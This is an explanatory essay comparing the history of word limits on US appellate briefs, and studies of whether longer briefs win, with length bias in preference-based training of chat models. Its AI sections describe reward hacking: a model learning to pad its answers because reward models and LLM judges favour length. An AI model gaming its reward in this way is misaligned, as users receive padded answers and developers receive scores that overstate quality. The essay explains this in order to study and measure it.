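# Brief Length in Court and Verbosity in AI Training

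## Briefs, reward models and three reasons why longer text may win

A brief is the written argument that a party to a lawsuit files with a court. In the US courts of appeals, which review the decisions of lower federal courts, judges decide most cases from the briefs and the trial record alone, and they have long complained about the length of the briefs. Developers of AI chat models have a similar problem. They train a model partly on the judgments of human or automated evaluators who compare its answers. Those evaluators often favour the longer answer, so the model learns to pad its answers with words that add no information or argument the reader needs.

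Courts have dealt with wordy lawyers for far longer than AI developers have dealt with wordy models, so their experience may be useful to developers. The comparison is limited, however, because a model in training gets feedback far more often than a lawyer does. A lawyer writes a brief once and may wait months for the result. A model in training writes thousands of answers, an evaluator scores them, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Over thousands of these adjustments, even a slight, unintended preference for length in the scores can change how the model writes.

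### How a federal civil appeal runs

The party that loses a civil case in a federal trial court can usually appeal. That party is then the appellant, and the party defending the decision is the appellee. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) explains that the courts of appeals must decide every appeal from a final decision of a trial court, whereas the Supreme Court picks a few dozen cases a year from thousands. In the 2025 fiscal year, the twelve regional courts of appeals decided 24,318 cases on the merits.

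Appeals judges hear no witnesses and take no new evidence, but work from the trial court's record. According to a guide for journalists on U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, the appellant has to show that the trial court made a legal error that affected its decision. The Second Circuit's *FRAP 31. Serving and Filing Briefs* sets the order in which the parties file. The appellant files a principal brief within 40 days after the record reaches the court, and the appellee files its own within 30 days of receiving the appellant's. The appellant may then file a shorter reply brief within 21 days. The appellant's first brief therefore has to explain the case to judges who know nothing of it yet, and is written before the appellant has seen the other side's answer, while the appellee can respond to a brief it has already read.

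Three judges, whom the court's staff assign at random, decide the appeal. The rule on hearings, reproduced in the Second Circuit's *FRAP 34. Oral Argument*, requires them to let the lawyers argue in person unless all three, having examined the briefs and the record, agree that argument is unnecessary because the appeal is frivolous, earlier decisions have settled the point, or the papers already present the matter well enough. The rule makes a hearing the default, but U.S. Courts' *Table B-10* shows that 76.2 per cent of the appeals judges decided on the merits in the year to September 2025 had no oral argument. The share was lower, at about 55 per cent, in the private civil cases that matter most here. Leaving out prisoners' petitions, U.S. Courts' *Table B-1* records 3,076 such appeals decided on the briefs and 2,526 after argument.

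Appeal judges affirm a decision when they leave it standing and reverse it when they upset at least part of it. They affirm far more often, so most appellants lose. This is partly because of the law. Appeal judges look at questions of law afresh, but they overturn findings of fact only where these are clearly erroneous, and they leave trial judges wide room on matters of discretion. Georgetown Law's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019) arranges these standards on a scale from no deference to complete deference. *The Futility of Appeal* (2005), an article on the "affirmance effect", considers further explanations: which disputes parties choose to appeal, judges' own attitudes and institutions, and the ordinary human tendency to leave things as they are.

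The measured strength of the inclination depends on how one counts reversals. U.S. Courts' *Table B-5* gives a reversal rate of 11.5 per cent for private civil appeals in the year to September 2025, or 647 of 5,602. *Too Many Notes*, by the law professors Sisk and Heise (2015), reports 34.4 per cent for a sample of civil appeals decided between 2010 and 2013 by the Ninth Circuit, the court for California and much of the American West. The official table lists a decision that affirms in part and reverses in part as "affirmed", while Sisk and Heise counted a reversal on any issue as a reversal. They also left out appeals in which a party had no lawyer and appeals that ended without a ruling on the merits. Neither figure is wrong, and most of the gap comes from these differences in counting rather than from a change in the courts.

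Because judges are inclined to affirm, an appellee can win without persuading them of anything. An appellant has to supply the facts and law that show an error and, as Sisk and Heise observe, has to guess which ground for reversal will appeal to the panel. Length might well be linked to success for one side and not for the other.

### How a chat model learns from preferences

A chat model is a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, which developers have trained further to give answers that people like. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so the usual method starts from comparisons. The developers take a prompt, get two answers to it, and ask someone which is better. Many thousands of these judgments make up the preference data. Besides ordinary annotators, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, lists expert raters,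 AI feedback and automatic checks as sources of judgments, and adds that the choice of source determines which distinctions the later stages can learn.

The next step turns verdicts into scores. Developers train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. The link between numbers and verdicts is the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it in two short steps. Give each answer a hidden strength p, always positive, and let the chance that A beats B be A's share of the total:

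P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Then write each strength as e raised to a score r, so that the score may take any value, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by p(A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, each answer has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of one point gives A a chance of about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points about 95 per cent. Developers fit the reward model by making the verdicts in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to both leaves every prediction unchanged. A score of 7 can therefore be interpreted only by comparison with the scores of other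 answers to the same prompt.

Length does not appear in these formulas, but it affects the scores through the annotators' verdicts. Suppose that annotators choose the longer answer 60 per cent of the time, and that nothing else in the data separates winners from losers. The best-fitting lead for the longer answer is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, whether the annotators learned more from the longer answers or merely took length as a sign of effort. *From Approximation to Emergence* says the score represents "whatever aspects of the response" the annotator was using.

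In the last step the developers train the chat model itself, which in this setting goes by the name of the policy: a rule for producing answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the ways in which models exploit flawed rewards, give the standard objective. The training algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

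KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for various answers have moved from those of the starting model. The constant β sets how heavily this movement is penalized. The policy stays near its starting point unless the gain in reward outweighs the penalty. Without the penalty, it could drift into strange text that happens to score well.

The penalty limits the preference for longer answers less than one might hope. The policy that maximises the objective exactly multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model would give two answers equally often, the longer one scores 0.41 points higher, as in the example above, and β is 0.1. The odds in favour of the longer answer become about 58 to 1, so a 60 to 40 preference among annotators has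 produced a policy that almost always writes the longer answer. Real training only approximates this optimum, and β varies, but the arithmetic shows how a mild preference can become a strong one, and in many experiments answers do grow longer as training goes on. Some methods adjust the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. They rest on much the same preference model, so the same point applies.

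Human labelling is slow and expensive, so developers now often replace it with an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers or chooses between them. The judge can supply the verdicts used to train a reward model, or score the policy's answers directly during training. Researchers also use such judges to rank finished models. Wang and colleagues point out that the replacement makes labelling easier to scale, but the policy then learns to satisfy one model's approximation of what people value, including that model's blind spots and language habits. In mathematics and programming, developers can instead use a checker that runs the code or compares the final result with a known one. The checker's verdict does not depend on prose style, but it also gives no credit for an honest or readable path to the result.

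### Three explanations for a link between length and success

If longer text does win more often, as longer appellant briefs did in Sisk and Heise's sample, there are at least three possible explanations.

The information explanation is that longer text wins because it contains more useful information. A longer brief may contain the fact or precedent that persuades the panel, and a longer answer may include the step a beginner needed. Sisk and Heise favour a similar explanation when they speak of "persuasive completeness", the idea that a thorough account, within the limits courts allow, is often the stronger one. If this is right, the evaluator is correctly rewarding useful content, and cutting the length would do harm.

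The confounding explanation is that a third factor drives both length and success. Sisk and Heise offer a version of this too. A complicated case takes more words to explain and may also give the trial judge more chances to make a reversible mistake, so long briefs and reversals would occur in the same appeals even if neither length itself nor the added content influenced the judges. This problem is smaller in preference data because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so a hard prompt cannot by itself explain why the longer answer won. Prompt difficulty can still mislead anyone who compares scores across prompts, and other common causes remain within a pair. For example, if one answer comes from a stronger model, and stronger models happen to write more, the longer answer will win for reasons unrelated to its length.

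The shortcut explanation is that evaluators use length as an easy sign of quality. An annotator with forty pairs of answers to compare may not check every claim, but can see at a glance which answer looks thorough. This is length bias in the strict sense, where a text scores higher because it is longer, with its quality held fixed. Wang and colleagues list verbosity among the surface features that correlate with high scores but don't cause success at the task, and they argue that such features survive when developers compress many human standards into one number. A judge could also use length as a shortcut, but it might count for or against a brief, since a long one can suggest a serious appeal or a desperate one.

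Sisk and Heise call it "absurd" to think that length in itself could cause success on appeal. This is surely sound as advice to lawyers against padding their briefs, but it is weaker as a finding, because their data include each brief's word count but no measure of what the words conveyed. They reject the shortcut explanation on grounds of common sense, without having tested it.

These explanations can all be true at once, and the shortcut works because longer text often contains more information. If thorough answers are usually longer, an evaluator who goes by length will usually be right, as long as writers aren't aiming for length. Once training rewards length, the writer can add it without being more thorough. Wang and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In their account, high scores reflect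 real quality early in training, but mostly reflect surface features as the pressure to score well increases.

### Evidence that would separate them

Statistical controls mainly address confounding. Sisk and Heise estimated the link between brief length and reversal while controlling for the type of issue, the stage at which the trial court ruled, the kinds of parties, the lawyers' experience, and whether the court held oral argument and published its opinion. A link that remains after these controls is harder to attribute to those factors, but it may still reflect complexity that they capture badly, since oral argument is only a rough sign of a difficult case. The panel also decides whether to hold oral argument after it has examined the briefs. If a full brief helps to win oral argument, then controlling for oral argument removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Even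 complete controls for the case cannot distinguish the information explanation from the shortcut explanation, because both predict that, of two equally complex appeals, the one with the longer brief will do better.

Rewrites can test whether an evaluator favors longer text when the information stays the same. A researcher restates an answer at greater length without adding a fact or an argument, then gives both versions to the same evaluator with the same prompt. If the longer version wins more often, the evaluator is using length or something that comes with it. The converse test keeps the word count and adds a missing fact. It is hard to change only the length. Restating a point may make it clearer to a novice, and an LLM that does the rewriting may also polish the style, so the comparison depends on checking the rewritten text for such changes. These tests are cheap to run with an LLM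 judge but impossible in a live appeal, because a party cannot file a short and a long version of one brief and have the same panel decide the case twice.

An intervention changes the process and observes the result. A court can lower its word limit, and a developer can subtract a length penalty, proportional to the length of the answer, from the reward and train again. The developer's experiment is much better because two training runs can share their data, prompts and starting model and differ only in the penalty. A new word limit applies to every lawyer in the circuit on the same day, while the caseload and the judges keep changing for other reasons. If the model trained with the penalty writes shorter answers that are just as accurate and useful, most of what it dropped was padding. If accuracy falls, some of the lost words carried information. Quality must be measured independently of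 the evaluator suspected of length bias, because a biased evaluator would mark the shorter answers down even if they had lost nothing.

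## Why courts limit the length of briefs and how lawyers got round the limits

English courts were making parties pay for long documents more than four centuries ago. In November 1593 the Star Chamber, a royal court at Westminster, was hearing a dispute about the River Lea in which the written questions for witnesses ran to four yards of parchment. The judges asked for a remedy, and the Lord Keeper laid down a rule, which Hawarde recorded in *Les reportes del cases in Camera Stellata*. A party whose pleading exceeded sixteen sheets of paper had to pay for copying the excess for the other side, and also owed costs if the judges found needless matter within the sixteen sheets.

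The charge for extra sheets worked much like a length penalty in AI training. It rose with the length of the document, regardless of content, and a clerk could apply it by counting sheets. The award of costs, however, depended on a judge who had read the pleading and could tell which lines were unnecessary.

Three years later another English court, the Chancery, punished a drafter by public humiliation. In Mylward v. Weldon (1596) the plaintiff's reply filled 120 sheets, although the court thought sixteen would have held everything relevant. The plaintiff's son Richard admitted drafting it. The Laboratorium's *Lawyers Never Learn* (2011) reprints the resulting order, which required the warden of the Fleet prison to cut a hole in the middle of the document, put Richard's head through it, and lead him bareheaded round Westminster Hall while the courts were sitting. The court was punishing padding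 rather than length as such, and could identify it only by comparing what Richard had written with what the case required.

### From pages to words

The US federal courts chose a fixed maximum, which anyone can check without reading the brief. Rule 28 of the first Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, adopted in 1967, allowed a principal brief 50 printed or 70 typed pages, and a 1979 amendment made the limit 50 pages for both. A page limit worked well enough when most lawyers used typewriters, which gave every letter the same width and left little choice of type size or spacing, but word processors gave lawyers that choice.

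*A short history of the 1998 amendment to Rule 32* (Struve, 2014) traces what happened next through the records of the advisory committee of judges, lawyers and academics that drafts the appellate rules. In 1994 printing experts told the committee that 50 pages from an office typewriter in 1970 would have held about 12,500 words. Fifty pages in a modern proportional typeface, in which an "i" takes less room than an "m", could hold well over 14,000 words without any tricks.

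Lawyers who wanted to cheat could pick a typeface with small lower-case letters, squeeze the gaps between letters and lines, or move text into single-spaced footnotes. According to Colloton (2015), in *Report of Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*, the committee's parent body concluded in 1997 that software could fit up to 40 per cent more material into a brief without exceeding the page limit. That would add up to 5,000 words to a 12,500-word brief. The drafters of the new rule wrote that computers had made the 50-page limit "virtually meaningless".

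Even a rule requiring double spacing could be read in more than one way. In *Games Lawyers Play*, an opinion column, the retired lawyer Tabler described litigants who took "double" to mean 24 points between lines, twice the size of 12-point type. Microsoft Word's double-spacing setting gives 28 points. A point is 1/72 of an inch, so a page with nine inches of text holds 27 lines at 24 points and 23 lines at 28 points. Tabler says a federal judge who recently faced this practice declined to punish it.

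The 1998 rule therefore limited a principal brief to 14,000 words and a reply to 7,000. A lawyer could skip the count by keeping the principal brief to 30 pages. The tricks gained nothing there because 30 pages hold only about 10,500 words, even with 40 per cent more text than a typewriter would fit. The drafters had also considered a limit of 90,000 characters but dropped it on learning that some word processors counted spaces and others did not.

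### The dispute over 14,000 words

In 2014 the committee proposed lowering the limit to 12,500 words. Its first argument was that its predecessors had raised the limit by accident in 1998, when they converted 50 pages into words at 280 words a page. The right rate depends on which pages one counts.

| Basis for the rate | Words per page | Words in 50 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriter, or 12-point Courier | 250 | 12,500 |
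| 210 Eighth Circuit briefs, filed 1995–1998 | 259 | 12,950 |
| Rate behind the present national limit | 260 | 13,000 |
| Rate behind the 1998 limit | 280 | 14,000 |

Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit, who had drafted the 1998 amendment, denied that it contained a conversion error. According to Colloton, Easterbrook said the figure of 14,000 words came from a Seventh Circuit rule, which was based on a count of professionally printed Supreme Court briefs. A similar count of briefs that law firms had produced without a professional printer gave about 13,000 words for 50 pages. The drafters chose the higher number because a generous limit would mean fewer motions for extra length. They cared more about a simple rule that would stop cheating than about reducing the maximum length.

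The minutes that Struve collected largely support his account. The committee had proposed 12,500 words in 1994, but returned to 14,000 by seven votes to one in 1995, after commentators objected that the lower figure would shorten the traditional brief. In 1997 some members said that 13,000 was closer to the old 50 pages, but the majority, several of whom did not want to reopen the controversy, kept 14,000. The committee's chair then told the parent body that a 50-page brief would include about 14,000 words, which presented a deliberately generous limit as equivalent to the old one.

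This history does not establish how long a brief ought to be, as several participants said. Judge Silberman (2015), of the D.C. Circuit, called the dispute over the committee's explanations "quite beside the point". His only question was whether briefs were now too long to persuade, and he thought they were. His court had capped principal briefs at 12,500 words before 1998, and in his experience many lawyers fill whatever limit they have with background and marginal arguments that obscure the central ones. He wanted the committee to give more weight to judges, as the "consumers" of briefs, than to the lawyers who write them.

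The minutes of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules (2015) give further reasons from judges on the committee, without naming them. One argued that the leading appellate lawyers who had written in were describing unusual cases, and suggested that of the roughly 6,200 cases the Eleventh Circuit decides a year, perhaps 200 are complex. Another had noticed that lawyers repeat a theme in the introduction, the statement of facts, the summary and the argument, and expected a tighter limit to encourage them to make each point once. All the active Tenth Circuit judges who took part also backed the cut, as did the Department of Justice, which wanted the rule or its official note to recognise that some cases need longer briefs.

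Most of the lawyers who commented opposed the reduction. Colloton counted 22 law firms or public interest groups, ten professional associations and 19 individual private lawyers against it. Their strongest argument was that it is hard to predict which arguments will win. An appellant usually forfeits any argument that the brief does not properly develop, and in most circuits has to write the brief before learning which three judges will decide the case. Mayer Brown's *Comments on Proposed Revisions to the Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2015), a letter from the law firm's appellate practice, reported that its members had repeatedly won on arguments that they had thought least likely to succeed and would have dropped from a shorter brief. A lawyer on the committee gave the example of Hamdan v. Rumsfeld, a Supreme Court case about military commissions. He and his colleagues had not expected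 the argument about Hamdan's exclusion from the courtroom to be decisive, and would have left it out under a tighter limit.

These recollections are of victories, and they leave out the appeals in which a further weak argument achieved nothing or drew attention away from a better one. Nobody counted those. Judges, as the lawyer from the Hamdan case pointed out, find it hard to know what they would be missing if briefs were shorter. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The proposed change to the length of federal appellate briefs*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, argued that the two sides disagree because judges know which arguments have just wasted their time, while lawyers have no lawful way to find that out as they write. The post tentatively opposed the cut. Judges' satisfaction with shorter briefs would be poor evidence that the cut did no harm, because they would never see the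 arguments that lawyers had removed.

Other objections were practical. The Council of Appellate Lawyers' *Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2015) argued that an unskilled writer would make the same mistakes in 12,500 words as in 14,000, while a lawyer with a complicated case would have to spend time and money asking for more room. The Fifth Circuit required such requests at least ten days before the brief was due, with a draft attached, which would give the other side an early look at the argument. Easterbrook also disliked the extra motions. Horvitz & Levy's *Briefs Are All About the Words, Not Pages* quotes his view that lawyers who think they need 14,000 words should be able to use them without asking, since most briefs in his circuit were shorter.

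The opponents could also cite Sisk and Heise's study, which Sisk had sent to the committee, but Colloton answered that the link it found between length and reversal did not show causation. The members then compromised on 260 words a page, which set the limits at 13,000 words for a principal brief and 6,500 for a reply. The new limits took effect on 1 December 2016.

### What the 2016 cut could change

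Under the final text in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure*, a court of appeals must accept a brief that keeps within the national limit, but may accept longer ones, either by local rule or by an order in a particular case. The 1998 rule had required every circuit to accept briefs of up to 14,000 words, even circuits that wanted shorter ones. The change let those circuits limit briefs to 13,000 words and let the others keep the 14,000-word limit.

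Four circuits kept the limit at 14,000 words. Morvillo Abramowitz (2016), a New York law firm, listed them as the Second, Seventh, Ninth and Federal Circuits and noted that they include some of the country's busiest. The New York City Bar Association (2016) supported the Second Circuit's decision because a lower limit might lead lawyers to file more motions for oversized briefs instead of writing shorter ones. The Second Circuit (2017) wrote the old limits of 14,000 and 7,000 words into its local rules.

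In 2026 the national limit is still 13,000 words, though Duane Morris' *A few words about word limits* gives the Ninth Circuit's as 14,000. In 2014 Easterbrook objected that limiting briefs in the courts of appeals to 12,500 words while the Supreme Court allowed 15,000 would create an "unjustified difference", as the Appellate Lawyers Association's *Judge Easterbrook on Replacing Page Limits With Word Limits* (2014) reported. The Supreme Court had cut its own limit to 13,000 words by 2024, according to The Conversation's *Supreme Court word count limits for lawyers, explained in 1,026 words* (2024).

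In April 2026 the rules committee discussed printing briefs on both sides of the paper and set up a subcommittee on whether to permit short introductions, according to Southern California Appellate News' *Tweaking FRAP 28 & 32* (2026). Two Eleventh Circuit judges had asked for the introductions. Eleven years earlier, a judge on the committee had listed the introduction among the places where lawyers repeat themselves.

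Colloton's report contains enough data for a rough upper bound on how much reading the 2016 cut saved. In the D.C. Circuit, 23 per cent of briefs had between 12,500 and 14,000 words, and another 4 per cent had more. In the Eighth Circuit the shares were about 19 and 4 per cent, counting only cases that went to oral argument. So roughly three-quarters of briefs were already below 12,500 words, the limit the committee first proposed. If every brief above that line had lost the full 1,000 words, the average in the D.C. Circuit would have fallen by about 270 words, or roughly one page. The saving could be larger if lawyers with simple cases also treat the limit as a guide to the proper length and aim somewhat below it, as Silberman's remark about lawyers who write to the limit might suggest.

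The rule-making record cannot show whether the cut made decisions better, worse or quicker, because it ends before the new limit took effect. It contains word counts, judges' and lawyers' opinions, and one study of outcomes, by Sisk and Heise, which predates the change. One judge on the committee said that the members would monitor the effects. Because some circuits moved to 13,000 words and others kept 14,000, a researcher could compare how brief lengths, reversal rates and time to decision changed in the two groups. The comparison would be imperfect because the courts chose their own group. Any effect on outcomes may also be too small to detect, since the change directly affected about a quarter of briefs, by at most 7 per cent of the old limit.

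### Getting round a word count

A word limit removed most of the gain from small type, but the word count became a new weak point. Under the rule, the lawyer, or a party without one, must certify the number of words and may rely on the word processor's count. The count includes headings, footnotes and quotations, but excludes the cover, the tables of contents and citations, the signature block and several other items.

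Some certificates of word count are false because they leave out the footnotes. Tabler described a lawyer in a federal trial court in Washington State who certified two briefs at 8,399 and 4,199 words when they contained 9,033 and 4,310. The lawyer said that Microsoft Word had excluded the footnotes without her knowledge. The judge was sceptical but imposed no formal sanction, and instead declined to read the footnotes. That remedy suits the breach, since it removes roughly what the lawyer had added and takes up none of the court's time.

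A wrong count may also be an honest mistake. In 2018 a man representing himself in the Seventh Circuit certified that his brief was under 14,000 words, but it exceeded that limit by more than 2,500. Easterbrook struck the brief and ordered him to explain why he should not be sanctioned for a false statement. The man had taken the number from Word's "Properties" panel, which is unreliable, especially for a brief with footnotes, instead of the program's word-count tool. LexBlog (2018) reported that Easterbrook accepted the explanation and told him to file a compliant brief.

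Other methods keep the certificate truthful but make the brief harder to read without removing any argument. Mayer Brown predicted in 2015 that a lower limit would encourage acronyms, "cheating" on the format of citations, and the loss of small words such as "that". Word processors generally count anything between two spaces as one word, so "Fed. R. App. P. 32" counts as five words and "Fed.R.App.P.32" as one. An acronym for a three-word agency saves two words each time it appears, but the reader has to remember what it stands for. Mayer Brown noted the irony that Silberman, who wanted the lower limit, was also one of the sharpest critics of acronyms in briefs. The character limit that the drafters abandoned in the 1990s would have left almost nothing to gain from the citation trick, but it would have rewarded acronyms even more.

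The firm also expected lawyers to cut careful references to the record and short descriptions of the cases they cite. These cuts would do more harm than acronyms, because the lost words help a judge or law clerk check a claim. The letter was a forecast by opponents of the change, who did not measure how often lawyers had already done such things under the 14,000-word limit.

### Borrowing words from another brief

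Lawyers can also get round the limit by relying on another party's brief. In an appeal with several appellants or appellees, Rule 28(i) allows parties on the same side to adopt parts of one another's briefs, so that two appellants with the same complaint need not each write it out in full. But two appellants with 14,000 words each could divide the issues between them, adopt each other's briefs, and present up to 28,000 words apiece.

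The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, held in Microsoft v. DataTern (2014) that parties cannot use Rule 28(i) to exceed the word count, because that would be "fundamentally unfair" to the others in the case.

The Eighth Circuit took the opposite view in 2017 in *Jim Sciaroni v. Target Corporation*. One appellant, Olson, had filed a brief of 13,909 words, 91 short of the limit, and then sent a letter adopting issues from the brief of another appellant, Sciaroni. The majority allowed this, reasoning that the rule limits only the words in a party's own principal brief and not the words it may adopt. They also thought that adoption would not usually cause the trouble that word limits exist to prevent, since the court and the parties have to deal with the other brief anyway. The dissent relied on DataTern and objected that Olson was evading the limit. It also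 warned that a party could get round the filing deadline by using a late letter to add issues that its own brief had left out.

Which court is right depends on the purpose of the limit. If the purpose is to save judges' time, the Eighth Circuit has the stronger position, at least when both briefs belong to the same appeal, because adopting the other brief adds little to read. If the purpose is to give each side an equal chance to argue, the Federal Circuit's objection is harder to answer. The drafters of the 1998 rule wanted both. They complained of wasted space, but they also wrote of a level playing field on which better typesetting would not let a party fit in more argument.

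The case for a strict rule is stronger when the borrowed text comes from a different appeal. In Promptu v. Comcast (2024), the appellee's counsel used a footnote to incorporate nearly 2,000 words from a brief in a companion case. He said he had not known of DataTern until the other side's reply brief cited it. The Federal Circuit (2024) believed him but faulted him for not withdrawing the argument once he knew. According to ABA Journal's *Court scolds Weil partner for brief found to 'incorporate by reference'*, DataTern had involved the same law firm, and the judges accepted that the new mistake was made in good faith. They imposed no penalty, but they barred any incorporation that would take a party over its word count and warned that sanctions "will likely result" from future breaches, as WilmerHale told its clients in *Federal Circuit Patent Watch* (2024).

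In September 2025 the same court penalized a party for breaking the word limit. Kartri and Marquis Mills sold nearly identical hookless shower curtains, and a trial court had found both liable for infringement. On appeal, each tried to incorporate large parts of the other's brief. Bloomberg Government's *Word-Limit Snag Means Curtain Seller Can’t Shed Patent Loss* (2025) reported that the court wiped out Marquis's liability but left Kartri liable for patent damages, because Kartri's reliance on its co-defendant's arguments broke the word-limit rule. The judges had already read the arguments that freed Marquis, so refusing them to Kartri saved no reading. The refusal held both parties to equal space, but it also led to opposite results for two sellers of almost the same curtain.

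## Appeals studies: do longer briefs win?

Lawyers who squeeze their citations or borrow an ally's pages evidently believe that extra words help them win. Sisk and Heise tested that belief on civil appeals the Ninth Circuit decided between 2010 and 2013. They were surprised to find that appellants with longer briefs won more often, even though judges usually advise lawyers to be brief. It is less clear whether the extra words contributed to the wins.

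### Four years of votes in the Ninth Circuit

For each year, Sisk and Heise drew 50 published opinions and 50 unpublished memoranda at random. The court publishes some decisions, such as those that clarify or change the law, but disposes of most appeals in memoranda. To match the court's actual mix, the main sample included all 50 memoranda but fewer published opinions, only 15 for 2013. The researchers replaced about a third of the memoranda they first drew, mostly because a party had no lawyer, so their results cover appeals with lawyers on both sides rather than the court's whole civil docket.

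The researchers usually took a brief's length from the lawyer's certificate, which sometimes omits the footnotes. When several parties on one side filed separate briefs, the researchers counted only the longest, so the data leave out words that a party adopted from an ally's brief.

They analyzed each judge's vote separately. The sample had 816 votes, 281 to reverse at least in part and 535 to affirm. Nearly all the panels had three judges, though two had eleven, so the votes come from roughly 270 appeals.

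Winning appellants' briefs averaged 10,355 words and losing ones 8,776, but the two groups overlapped a great deal. If the lengths in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen winning brief would be longer than a randomly chosen losing one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The pattern is more uneven when the briefs are grouped by length. The overall reversal rate was 34.4 per cent, but it was zero for appellants' briefs of up to 3,000 words, nearly 55 per cent for those of 10,001 to 11,000 words, and around 45 per cent for those of 12,001 to 14,000 words.

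To allow for differences between cases, Sisk and Heise used logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that can go only two ways. With p as the probability that a judge votes to reverse, the model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × appellant's words + b₂ × appellee's words + other factors

The other factors are the controls for the case, the parties and the lawyers. A positive b₁ means that, among appeals alike in these respects, a longer appellant's brief went with a higher chance of reversal. Sisk and Heise found it positive, with p < 0.01. (This p is a different quantity. If length and outcome were unrelated, chance would produce a link this strong less than once in a hundred samples.) Their results table shows the coefficient as 0.00 because it measures the effect of a single word and they rounded it to two decimal places. Their graph of predicted probabilities shows the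 size of the effect better, and the predictions closely follow the raw rates.

The formula has only one term for the appellant's brief length, so its predicted chance of reversal must either keep rising or keep falling as briefs get longer. But the raw reversal rate peaks at 10,001 to 11,000 words and is about ten percentage points lower near the limit. That drop fits poorly with Sisk and Heise's suggestion that appellants in complex appeals may still gain from extra words up to 14,000. However, each band has only a few dozen appeals, so the drop could also be chance.

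The length of the appellee's brief made no significant difference in the main model (p = 0.652). Appellees who lost wrote 10,491 words on average, and those who won wrote 9,752, so both sides wrote more in appeals that ended in reversal, as the confounding explanation predicts. But the appellant's length still predicted the outcome after the model controlled for the appellee's length. A cause that lengthened both briefs equally would not easily explain that. The appellee writes second, though, and may write more because the appellant did, so its brief is not an independent measure of how complicated the case was.

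When Sisk and Heise analyzed only published decisions, longer appellee briefs were associated with affirmance (p < 0.01). They suggest that in important cases the appellee also needs room to argue. That is a reasonable guess, but the result comes from one alternative analysis and did not hold in the main sample.

Sisk and Heise reject the idea that length itself wins appeals, but they warn that a lower word limit might hurt appellants most, particularly plaintiffs, because trial judges had ended nearly three-quarters of the sampled cases before trial. The correlation between longer briefs and reversals isn't enough to support that warning, since complicated cases might produce both while the extra words persuade nobody. A lower limit would harm appellants only if the words they cut would have changed a judge's mind.

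### Three votes from one panel

The 816 votes contain much less information than 816 separate appeals would. The judges on a panel read the same briefs and usually vote the same way, so one appeal with a long winning brief normally enters the data three times. Treating those votes as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

The usual remedy is clustering, which widens the margin of error for observations that have something in common. Sisk and Heise clustered the votes by judge, which accounts for a judge who is more inclined than others to reverse and sat on several of the sampled panels. They would have had to cluster by case to account for three judges voting on the same appeal.

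A rough check using the published averages puts the gap of 1,579 words at about six times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) if every vote is independent, and about three and a half times if each panel of three counts only once. Chance would rarely produce even the smaller ratio, so longer appellants' briefs probably did go with reversal in these years. The adjusted result is less secure, because counting each appeal three times can make the margin of error too small by a factor of up to 1.7, the square root of three. After correcting for the full factor, a result that only just reached p < 0.01 would miss even the usual standard of 0.05, while a much stronger one would still meet it.

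The shortest briefs all lost, which illustrates the same problem. This result rests on 39 observations, or about 13 appeals at three votes each. If each appeal had the average 34.4 per cent chance of reversal, the chance of 13 affirmances in a row would be roughly 1 in 240. But the reversal rate was only 16.4 per cent where the court heard no oral argument. If most of the short briefs came from such appeals, 13 straight losses would happen about one time in ten. A lawyer may also write only 2,500 words because there is little to say for the client, in which case another 5,000 would not have helped.

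The data also can't show whether the upward trend between 3,000 and 14,000 words would continue to, say, 25,000, because the 14,000-word limit kept almost all briefs below it. Sisk and Heise accept that more words must stop helping at some point, and claim only that thoroughness may help within the space courts allow.

### How padding can lose cases and still look successful

A correlation of this kind can mislead. Suppose there are 100 simple appeals and 100 complex ones, and padding a brief always lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points. If lawyers pad more often in complex cases, and complex cases are easier to win, padded briefs could still win more often overall.

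| | Lean briefs | Lean briefs that win | Padded briefs | Padded briefs that win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple appeals | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 3 (15%) |
| Complex appeals | 20 | 10 (50%) | 80 | 36 (45%) |
| All appeals | 100 | 26 (26%) | 100 | 39 (39%) |

Padding lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points in both simple and complex appeals, yet padded briefs win 39 per cent of the time overall and lean ones 26 per cent. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises because 80 per cent of the padded briefs, but only 20 per cent of the lean ones, come from complex appeals, which are 30 points more likely to succeed than simple ones with the same kind of brief. This 60-point difference in the share of complex appeals gives the padded group an advantage of 18 points (60 per cent of 30). Subtracting the five-point effect of padding leaves the padded briefs 13 points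 ahead.

A researcher who knew which appeals were complex could compare appeals of similar complexity and find that padding lowers the chance of winning. But researchers have to rely on an imperfect sign of complexity, such as whether the court heard oral argument. Suppose the sign is right for 80 per cent of complex appeals and 80 per cent of simple ones, whether the brief is lean or padded. Among appeals marked as complex, lean briefs would then win 35 per cent of the time and padded briefs 43 per cent. Among those marked as simple, lean briefs would win 22 per cent and padded briefs 30 per cent. After controlling for complexity, the researcher would report that padding raises the win rate by eight percentage points, when it actually lowers it by five. Padding would still look harmless if the sign were right 95 per cent of the time.

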